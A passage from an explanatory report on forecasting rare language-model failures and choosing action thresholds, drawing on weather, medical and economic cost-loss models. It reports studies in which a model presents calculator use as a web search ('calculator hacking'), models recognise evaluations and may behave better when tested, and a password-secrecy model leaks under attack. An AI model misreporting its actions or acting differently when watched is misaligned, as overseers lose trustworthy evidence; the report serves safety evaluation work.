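| Misaligned actions: share of instructions that lead to them | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, makes the forecasts look less useful than they were, because some of the probabilities were so tiny that an error of several powers of ten would not matter. The forecasts for the worst misuse query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives 86 percent for extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000.

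The summary also reports that the method's error on misaligned actions was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler baseline. Those averages include questions on which some test query had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On the remaining questions, which are the ones that need a forecast, the error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. Most of the misuse results also concern the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller and more realistic experiment used sampled answers. When the worst query passed 50 percent in deployment but not in the test, the method predicted this three times out of four.

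Estimating small probabilities by sampling a model directly takes many answers. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time, and those answers have an average weight of 0.001, the estimate for the real model is 0.01 percent. Their method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the safe and unsafe versions in varying proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolate to the safe version. This took up to 30 times fewer samples on one small model, but it depends on a straight-line pattern that they found by experiment and that may not hold elsewhere. Both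 methods estimate failure rates for known queries and do not predict which queries users will send.

### Which way the extrapolation errs

At the costs in the running case, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line through the top ten scores underestimated the worst misuse query 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain this tendency to overestimate by splitting the error, the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment, into parts:

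error = T + C − G + remainder

T comes from fitting a line to only a few top scores. It is positive on average for almost any settings a tester would choose, even when the true tail is straight. With ten scores and a deployment ten times as large as the test, it has about the same effect as forecasting for a deployment 2.2 times too large. C depends on how the tail bends, and it raises the forecast error if high scores thin out faster than the line implies and lowers it if they thin out more slowly.

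The dangerous part, G, appears when the deployment contains a rare kind of query with a high failure rate and the test contains none. Suppose one query in 5,000 is of this kind and produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82 percent chance of missing this kind. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 might be the 2.1 percent in the earlier example, even though the deployment would contain about 20 queries that each have a 50 percent chance of producing the behaviour.

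Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts, although the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing of the same work describes overestimation as the typical case. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size that was worst for each model. Larger models did not do consistently better or worse.

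The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test. For a similar measure on one model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000, although the deployment was always ten times as large as the test. A planner therefore cannot rely on the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

### Training models to fail predictably

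Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself, rather than improving the forecasting method, to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in a simulated deployment. In their main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and a few specially optimised attacks were usually absent from the test but present in deployment. Fine-tuning reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, or training the model not to leak, reduced it less than 6-fold. In a second experiment, in which an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training to do the task well (15-fold).

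Training a model in this way can also make it worse, because a model that fails often can be easy to predict. When the researchers left out a restriction blocking changes that would raise the risk, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. In the first runs on real WildChat prompts, the trained models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the better forecasts from those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error 3.2-fold.

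The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, and in most of the language experiments they scored only the first word or word fragment of a reply. They also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the score does not capture. They checked for this by looking for passwords later in the replies and found none in the trained models. A developer using the method would need similar checks, based on measurements not used in training.

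### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company forecasts a new model's rate of misbehaviour. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automatic grader counts the bad replies. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by applying the same grader to the new model's real conversations and comparing the two rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the later rate.

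*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the fuller account by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the much simpler forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average over all 20. It did best on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simpler forecast on 8 of them, but a planner finds out which rates changed that much only after the release.

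The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. OpenAI reports that the simulation would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A planner relying on that forecast would have expected 170 cases in ten million replies instead of the 3,520 implied by the actual rate.

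Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could therefore make these forecasts much more reliable. It would not help with the rarest failures, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would still occur 50 times in ten million messages.

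### When use differs from the tests

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of use the sample represents. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment queries, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Angell and colleagues found that even rewriting a query without hostile intent can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

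Checking that test prompts resemble real ones overall is not enough, because the riskiest queries are too few to affect the comparison. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of risk scores can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough.

Outside testers have a harder time because they cannot see a company's recent conversations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private ones. When the company replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for common misbehaviour.

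A planner can correct for a difference between test and deployment if its size has a known limit. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if queries at each high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, forecasting for a deployment ten times as large makes up for the difference. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 2.1 to 5.4 percent, the figure for a million. But the planner has to judge what the limit is, and no multiplier can account for a kind of query that never occurs in the population from which the tests are drawn.

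### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled almost all conversations from traditional evaluations, such as the coding test SWE-Bench, as evaluations, but gave that label to only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated and for any reasoning about oversight, and found similar rates in real and replayed conversations.

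Test recognition weakens the evidence most if the model always behaves well when it notices a test. Then only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. If it recognises 90 percent of 1,000 tests, a clean result provides only as much evidence as 100 unrecognised tests, and the 3/n bound rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. Running 10,000 tests of the same kind would bring the bound back to 0.3 percent, but more tests will not help if the model recognises all of them.

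This is a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and may not act differently if it does. OpenAI's figures measure recognition, not its effect on behaviour. They still suggest that a planner should give more weight to a clean result from replayed conversations than to one from an artificial test of the same size. The searches of written reasoning could also miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection of some misbehaviour depends on models continuing to reason legibly.

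### Agents that act in long sequences

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs and editing files. The chance that a task includes a harmful action grows with the number of actions. If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, a 500-action task has a 4.9 percent chance of including at least one harmful action.

An agent's actions are not independent, because each one changes the files, error messages and opportunities the agent meets at the next step. A test of single actions may therefore never reach the situations in which the agent would misbehave. Realistic tests of whole tasks are difficult because, as OpenAI notes, one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and replaying them on live systems could be dangerous.

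OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. It drew on 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to simulate the use of GPT-5.5. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, after OpenAI gave the model simulating the tools more information, including the original files and a database of past tool responses. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in its real use.

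That is a good test of the simulation but a weaker test of forecasting, because GPT-5.4 had produced the original records and the simulation replaced only the last turn of each one. It could show what GPT-5.5 would do in a situation that GPT-5.4 had reached, but not which situations GPT-5.5 would reach over a long task, some of which might not appear in the records.

### What to infer from a clean test

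A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for similar queries, and only if the model behaves as it did during the test. In most other cases, a planner should correct the estimated risk upwards. Failures can be more common in deployment than estimated if the test left out some kinds of query, people use the model in new ways, the model recognises when it is being tested, or it carries out long sequences of actions.

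There are two main reasons to correct a forecast downwards. First, extrapolation from the top ten scores tends to overshoot when the test includes every important kind of query. Second, many safety tests consist of prompts that testers chose because they cause failures, so the failure rate on those prompts overstates the rate in ordinary use. Finding no failures on such prompts is stronger evidence of safety than finding none on the same number of ordinary queries, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

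Planners should base the size of the correction on the forecaster's past errors, as with forecasts of capability. If half of OpenAI's forecasts are within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, and its forecasts are too high as often as too low, the true rate will be more than 1.5 times the forecast about one time in four. A planner who would lose heavily from a miss should also ask whether another 21-fold error would change the decision.

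In the running case, safeguards are worth applying if the chance of danger is above 1 percent. Suppose the developer starts with an estimate of 2 percent, and the tests would catch 60 percent of dangerous models and never flag a harmless one. After a clean result, the chance of danger is 0.02 × 0.4/(0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98), or about 0.8 percent, and the developer can release the model without safeguards. If the tests would catch only 30 percent of dangerous models, perhaps because such models often recognise them, the chance after a clean result is still 1.4 percent, and the developer should apply the safeguards. A clean result changes the decision only if the tests would catch more than about half of all dangerous models. The developer can't infer that share from the number of tests, but could estimate it by running the same tests on models known to misbehave and counting how many they catch.

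## Weighing the two errors and setting a threshold for action

The 1 percent break-even point in the running case depends only on the costs of the two mistakes. A planner who can estimate both costs can calculate the equivalent point, called the action threshold, for any decision. When the probability of danger is above this threshold, acting has a lower expected cost than not acting.

### The formula

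The calculation uses the extra cost of each mistake compared with the right choice, which is its regret. In the running case this is 1 for a false alarm (C_FA) and 99 for a miss (C_M). With a probability of danger p, acting has an expected extra cost of (1 − p)C_FA and not acting has one of pC_M. The two are equal at

p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

which here is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. Doubling both costs leaves p* unchanged, because only their ratio matters. From here on, the cost ratio compares these extra costs, so it is 99 in the running case instead of 100.

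Weather forecasters have used this rule for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. In this model, a user can pay C for protection or risk a loss of L, and should pay when the probability of bad weather is above C/L. This is the same formula with C_FA = C and C_M = L − C. Studies of real decisions estimate C/L at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

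Because users have different thresholds, one yes-or-no warning cannot suit them all. Richardson found that yes-or-no five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts were worthless to users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. Similarly, an AI evaluator who reports only that a model is "safe" has chosen a threshold for everyone who reads the report.

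Richardson measures a forecast's value as the saving it brings divided by the saving from perfect foresight. In the running case, the sharper of the two forecasters cut the cost of handling 1,000 models from 1,000 to 400. Perfect foresight would have cut it to 20, so the forecasts had a value of 600/980, or 61 percent. The same forecasts would be worthless to a developer who loses only 5 from a miss, because that developer's threshold for action is 20 percent and the forecaster's two figures, 9 percent and 0.25 percent, are both below it.

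Pauker and Kassirer published a medical version in 1975. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If B is 99 and H is 1, the threshold is again 1 percent. They say few doctors use the model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

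### Starting from the forecast

Many planners have a forecast but cannot put a price on a catastrophe. They can turn the formula round and ask how large the cost ratio would have to be. Acting on a forecast p is justified if

C_M / C_FA > (1 − p)/p

| Forecast probability of danger | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

At a forecast of 5 percent, the planner only has to judge whether a miss would be more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Two advisers who put the ratio at 1,000 and 100,000 don't need to agree on it, because both would act.

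The same step can show when a dispute about the forecast doesn't affect the decision. For the three teams with estimates of 0.5, 2 and 4 percent, the break-even ratios are 199, 49 and 24. A planner who is confident that the true ratio is above 199 should act whichever team is right.

### More than two actions

Planners can usually choose among measures of different strength. Suppose the developer could also monitor how people use the model. Monitoring costs 0.2 and reduces the loss if the model is dangerous from 100 to 30.

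| Action | Expected cost | At 0.2% | At 1% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100p | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Monitor use | 0.2 + 30p | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Full safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are now two thresholds, each equal to the extra cost of the stronger measure divided by the extra loss it prevents. Monitoring becomes worthwhile at 0.2/70, or 0.29 percent, and full safeguards become the better choice at 0.8/30, or 2.7 percent. At the old threshold of 1 percent, monitoring has half the expected cost of either alternative. But an intermediate measure is not always useful. If monitoring prevented only 10 of the 100 units of loss, it would beat plain release only above 2 percent, where full safeguards already have a lower expected cost.

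Testing can also be the intermediate action. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. Suppose that a test costs 0.1, catches 60 percent of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, testing it and applying safeguards only if the test finds danger has an expected cost of 0.1 + 40.6p. This option has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.17 and 2.2 percent. Below that range, danger is too unlikely to justify the test, and above it, a clean result is too weak as evidence to justify release.

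Safeguards may fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the medical model to treatments that sometimes do not work. If the safeguards prevent only 80 percent of the loss, the developer should apply them above a probability of 1/80, or 1.25 percent, instead of 1 percent. Imperfect safeguards can also make it worth withholding the model altogether. If withholding costs 5, it becomes the best choice when p is above 20 percent, because the expected cost of using the safeguards, 1 + 20p, is then more than 5. With perfect safeguards that cost would stay at 1, so the developer would never need to withhold the model.

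### What a miss costs

The harm from a miss depends partly on how long the damage continues. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of damage a month. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after two months, the total damage is 20 units and the threshold for action is 5 percent. A developer who has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, cannot recall them. If the damage then continues for ten months, the total is 100 units and the threshold is 1 percent. A forecast of 3 percent would therefore justify action by the second developer but not by the first.

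The threshold also depends on whose losses the planner counts. If a developer would bear only 10 of the 100 units, through lawsuits and lost customers, its private threshold is 10 percent, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. Both calculations are correct for the losses they include, so better forecasts would not close the gap. This gap is the usual economic argument for liability and regulation.

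### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm deprives people of benefits while they wait, and some may die as a result. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with launching it immediately, at some risk that it kills everyone. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Each person would then lose 1,360 years by refusing a safe system and 40 by launching a deadly one. Refusing therefore gives people a longer life expectancy only if the risk that the system is deadly exceeds a threshold of 1,360/(1,360 + 40), or 97 percent. If a safe system would add only 20 years of life, the threshold is 33 percent.

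Bostrom's arithmetic is sound, but many people would reject how he weighs the two errors. His calculation counts only people now alive and averages their years of life, so a small chance of very long lives can outweigh a near-certainty that everyone dies soon. It also considers only going ahead now or never. His later models include a delay for safety work, which is often best when the initial risk is high. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a moral view on which the years that living people would lose are negligible compared with the importance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.

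Someone with that view could put the cost ratio in the millions. In Bostrom's first example it is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. People using these two ratios could both accept a forecast of 10 percent and still reach opposite decisions, and more forecasting research would not resolve their disagreement. A planner can calculate the threshold under each set of values and check whether the forecast lies between them. If it does, the dispute is about values, and people should argue about those instead of the forecast.

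Competition affects the costs of both errors. A developer who holds back may lose business to a less careful company, which makes a false alarm more expensive. Safeguards also prevent less harm if a rival would have caused it anyway. In the running case, if rivals would cause the same harm 60 percent of the time, the developer's safeguards prevent an average loss of 40 instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 1 to 2.5 percent. The economist Charles Jones, in an interview with Gilson (2026), calls this race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's rational choice leads to a worse result for all. Even if every company applied the formula correctly, they would all still accept a risk that none would take if the others held back. A government that can bind all of them should therefore base its threshold on the full loss.

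False alarms can also reduce the public's trust in a forecaster. With a threshold of 1 percent, up to 99 of every 100 warnings will be false even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the cost-loss model. In their simplest version, the share of people who heed a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. When protection costs little compared with the loss, the best warning threshold is about 58 percent, however low C/L is. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60 percent, for early warnings of severe weather.

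This is weak support for high thresholds in AI. Roulston and Smith assumed the relation between false alarms and trust, which they say researchers understand poorly. In a version with rare events and a very impatient public, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5 percent, because people ignored most warnings regardless. Lost trust also matters only when someone else has to act on the warning. A developer that applies safeguards to its own model does not need the public to believe a warning, although its safety team may need to convince executives. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by publishing probabilities and letting readers choose their own thresholds.

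### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence is the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the formula, since at a cost ratio of 99 a planner should act on a 1 percent chance.

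Stronger versions of the precautionary principle prohibit an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. For AI, that could mean an indefinite ban, since ruling out a rare failure may take millions of trials.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including precaution. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. He argues that people overlook this because they notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, more readily than others. Bostrom's paper applies a similar objection to AI. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline.

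One reply is that the risks on both sides need not be equal. Delay usually only postpones a technology, while extinction is permanent. Bostrom would answer that death is also permanent for the people who die during the delay, so the difference is one of scale. Sunstein himself accepts a special principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided planners also consider what the precautions cost.

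The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that planners should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what that option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Advanced AI plausibly meets the first and third conditions. Bostrom and the advocates of delay disagree about the second, because he thinks that people have centuries of life to gain, so the principle cannot settle their dispute.

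### Estimates from economics

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they regulate roads and pollution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same method to AI. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. The best level of spending depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. In the paper's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, at most half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

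Jones also ran 10 million simulations with most of these values drawn at random. The average best level was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent. These figures give no weight to future generations. When he also counted as many future people as are alive today, the average rose to 18.4 percent.

In a third of the original runs, the best level of spending was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. By Jones's approximate test for whether any spending is worthwhile, the benefits of the first spending are three times its cost at the baseline values. Spending would therefore stop being worthwhile if the risk fell below about a third of 1 percent, or if money were less than a third as effective. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. The 8.1 percent average comes from treating almost every level of effectiveness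 as equally likely, so it is much less secure than the conclusion that a 1 percent risk can justify large sums if the money works.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them. They do not think democratic governments can base policy on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

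How much people lose by forgoing AI depends on how much they benefit from becoming richer. In an earlier model, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best plan is to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the gains from extra consumption shrink somewhat faster, as many economists assume, the best plan is to stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead, the best plan in both cases is not to use the AI at all.

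Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration. His model also leaves out the growth that would occur without advanced AI. Houlden (2024), which extends *The AI Dilemma*, shows that including this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. When estimating what would be lost by delay, a planner should count only the benefits that would not arrive without advanced AI. But Jones also finds that if AI reduces mortality as well, large risks can become acceptable even when extra consumption is worth little, because lives saved offset lives risked.

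### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The formula breaks down if the expected loss is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman described such a case in a 2009 paper on climate change and called the result a "dismal theorem". It assumes that planners have limited data on how bad things can get, so the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow. It also assumes that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. An extra unit of guaranteed future consumption then has infinite expected value, and the present generation should give up almost anything to provide it.

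The same difficulty arises in a simple example. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and each loss ten times larger is a fifth as likely as the one before.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

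Each row adds twice as much to the expected cost as the row before it. If the analyst stops at 10,000, the expected cost is 0.7, so safeguards that cost 1 are not worth buying. Including one more row reverses the decision, even though that row concerns an event whose probability, 8 in a million, no test could confirm.

William Nordhaus, another economist who worked on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions and that societies do not pay unlimited sums to avoid remote catastrophes. Robert Pindyck showed that the infinity disappears if there is any limit on how much a further loss can hurt. Weitzman accepted that real analyses need such a limit, but he was concerned that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it, as it does in the example above.

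The values that governments place on a life provide one possible limit. At $10 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of everyone's death is worth $10 per person, a finite sum that planners can compare with other uses of the money. People who count future generations will set the limit higher. But a forecast of one in a million is hard to trust, because supporting it would take about three million independent cases without an event. Before multiplying such a number by a vast loss, a planner should at least ask for evidence that the route to the harm is real.

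### Counting caution twice

The threshold already accounts for a miss being worse than a false alarm, so a forecaster who raises the probability because the stakes are high counts that difference twice. Suppose the best estimate of danger is 0.2 percent. To be safe, the forecaster triples it to 0.6 percent and the planner cuts the threshold from 1 to 0.5 percent. Neither change alone would have altered the decision, but together they lead the developer to apply safeguards. The developer now applies them whenever the best estimate is above about 0.17 percent, which treats a miss as about 600 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that nobody chose.

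Raising a forecast because similar forecasts have proved too low is different. That corrects a known error, and it would be right even if the two mistakes cost the same. (Some planners make this correction in the threshold instead, which works equally well as long as they do it only once.)

Planners can also double-count in the opposite direction. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, because the outcome then enters both the probability and the losses. Similarly, a forecast of a 2 percent chance that a model "causes serious harm" already accounts for the chance that nobody misuses it. If the planner then multiplies the loss of 100 by a 30 percent chance of misuse, the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.6 and the developer wrongly skips the safeguards.

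Language models often fail to keep their forecasts separate from the costs of errors. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases written from 20 public datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. One case described a student who had failed every course and asked how likely the student was to drop out. The researchers first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence along with the costs of the two errors, and asked for a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs, which set thresholds for action from 9 to 91 percent, and eight ways of framing the choice, such as insurance, betting or a guaranteed payment.

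When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given, and larger models were barely more consistent. Introducing the costs also moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Yamin and colleagues measured only the size of these shifts, so the figures do not show whether the models became more cautious when a miss was worse. But a shift of 16 points in either direction would be far larger than a threshold of 1 percent.

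Asking the models to reason step by step reduced contradictory decisions to 5 to 8 percent for three of the six. Fine-tuning also helped, although the models still had trouble with types of payoff not included in their training. In some cases, the researchers withheld one or both costs. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing only 11 to 43 percent of the time. After fine-tuning to give short answers, they did so 85 to 99.7 percent of the time.

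Yamin and colleagues say that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent, and they themselves tested cost ratios only up to 10. Their method is still a useful precaution with any model used to generate scenarios. The planner can ask for the probability in a separate conversation that does not mention the costs, and then apply the threshold without the model's help.

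## Correcting the threshold when the forecast is miscalibrated

The formula for the action threshold assumes that events forecast at 1 percent happen 1 percent of the time. If they don't, a planner who can see from past cases how the forecaster errs should correct the forecast and keep the threshold. If planners know only that the forecast may be too high or too low, they can't correct it and have to change the decision rule instead.

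### Correcting a known error

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which events given that probability happened in the past. The planner groups old forecasts by their stated value v and calculates how often the event happened in each group. These frequencies form a calibration curve, c(v). Suppose events given a 0.5 percent chance happened 1.5 percent of the time. In the running case, the developer should read the next forecast of 0.5 percent as 1.5 percent and apply the safeguards, because 1.5 percent is above the 1 percent threshold.

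Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that, when the forecast is the only information available, no rule does better on average than correcting the forecast and keeping the original threshold. Moving the threshold instead works equally well if the calibration curve never falls, meaning that a higher forecast never corresponds to a lower actual risk. For example, if a developer's threshold is a 1 percent risk and the forecaster always understates the risk threefold, the developer could leave the forecasts alone and act above 0.33 percent.

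Recalibration also works when the calibration curve falls. Suppose that forecasts of 0.5 percent came true 1.5 percent of the time, but forecasts of 2 percent came true only 0.8 percent of the time. The developer should act on the lower forecast and not on the higher one, which no single threshold on the raw forecasts can achieve.

Neither method can separate cases that received the same forecast. Suppose a group of models all have a recalibrated forecast of a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous. Half are agents with a true risk of 1.5 percent, and half are simple chatbots with a true risk of 0.1 percent. Releasing them all without safeguards costs an average of 0.8 per model, while safeguarding only the agents would cost 0.55. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation the grouping loss, and they show that it does the most harm when the recalibrated forecast is close to the threshold.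 One remedy is to recalibrate agents and chatbots separately, but each group then needs its own record.

In tests on hate speech detection with six existing models and 14 datasets, the simplest recalibration method gave larger gains than the more elaborate ones. It fits a step-shaped curve that never falls. Further gains came mainly from methods that also used the text itself, such as retraining the model's last layer.

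### What miscalibration costs

An uncorrected error costs nothing unless it changes the decision. When the stated and corrected probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold, Perez-Lebel and colleagues' formula gives an average loss of

(C_FA + C_M) × |c(v) − p*|

In the running case, the two costs add up to 100 and the threshold is 1 percent. If the true probability is 1.5 percent but the forecast is 0.5 percent, the developer skips safeguards that it should have applied. The expected loss is 100 × (1.5 percent − 1 percent), or 0.5 units per model. Forecasting 90 percent when the true probability is 50 percent loses nothing, although the error is 40 times as large, because the developer would apply safeguards either way.

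The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, does not capture this difference because it averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, wherever on the scale they occur. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 40 percent when the chance of rain is 20 percent, and 60 percent when it is 80 percent. The average gap is 20 points, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent makes the same choice every day as they would if they knew the true chance of rain.

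Hu and Wu propose the calibration decision loss, which measures miscalibration by its effect on decisions. For a given decision, they calculate how much recalibrating the forecasts would raise the average payoff. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that when the loss is low, nobody who trusts the forecasts could gain much by switching to a different action for some of the stated probabilities.

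The calibration decision loss is never more than twice the expected calibration error and never less than its square. Two examples from Gopalan and Hu show why these bounds are so far apart. In the first, a forecaster always says 50 percent and the true frequency is 51 percent. Someone whose threshold lies between the two makes the wrong choice every time, and the calibration decision loss is 2 percent of the range of payoffs. In the second, the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale and each is 1 point too high. Few are close to any one threshold, so the loss is only about 0.01 percent of the range of payoffs. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like the first example, because many of them are low and so is the threshold.

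High stakes also weaken the guarantee. Costs in the running case range from 0 to 100, so the loss is up to 100 times as large as on Hu and Wu's scale. An expected calibration error of half a percentage point, excellent for most purposes, guarantees only that the developer loses no more than 2 × 0.005 × 100 = 1 unit per model. The developer could match that guarantee without any forecasts by applying safeguards to every model.

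### Better forecasts and better decisions

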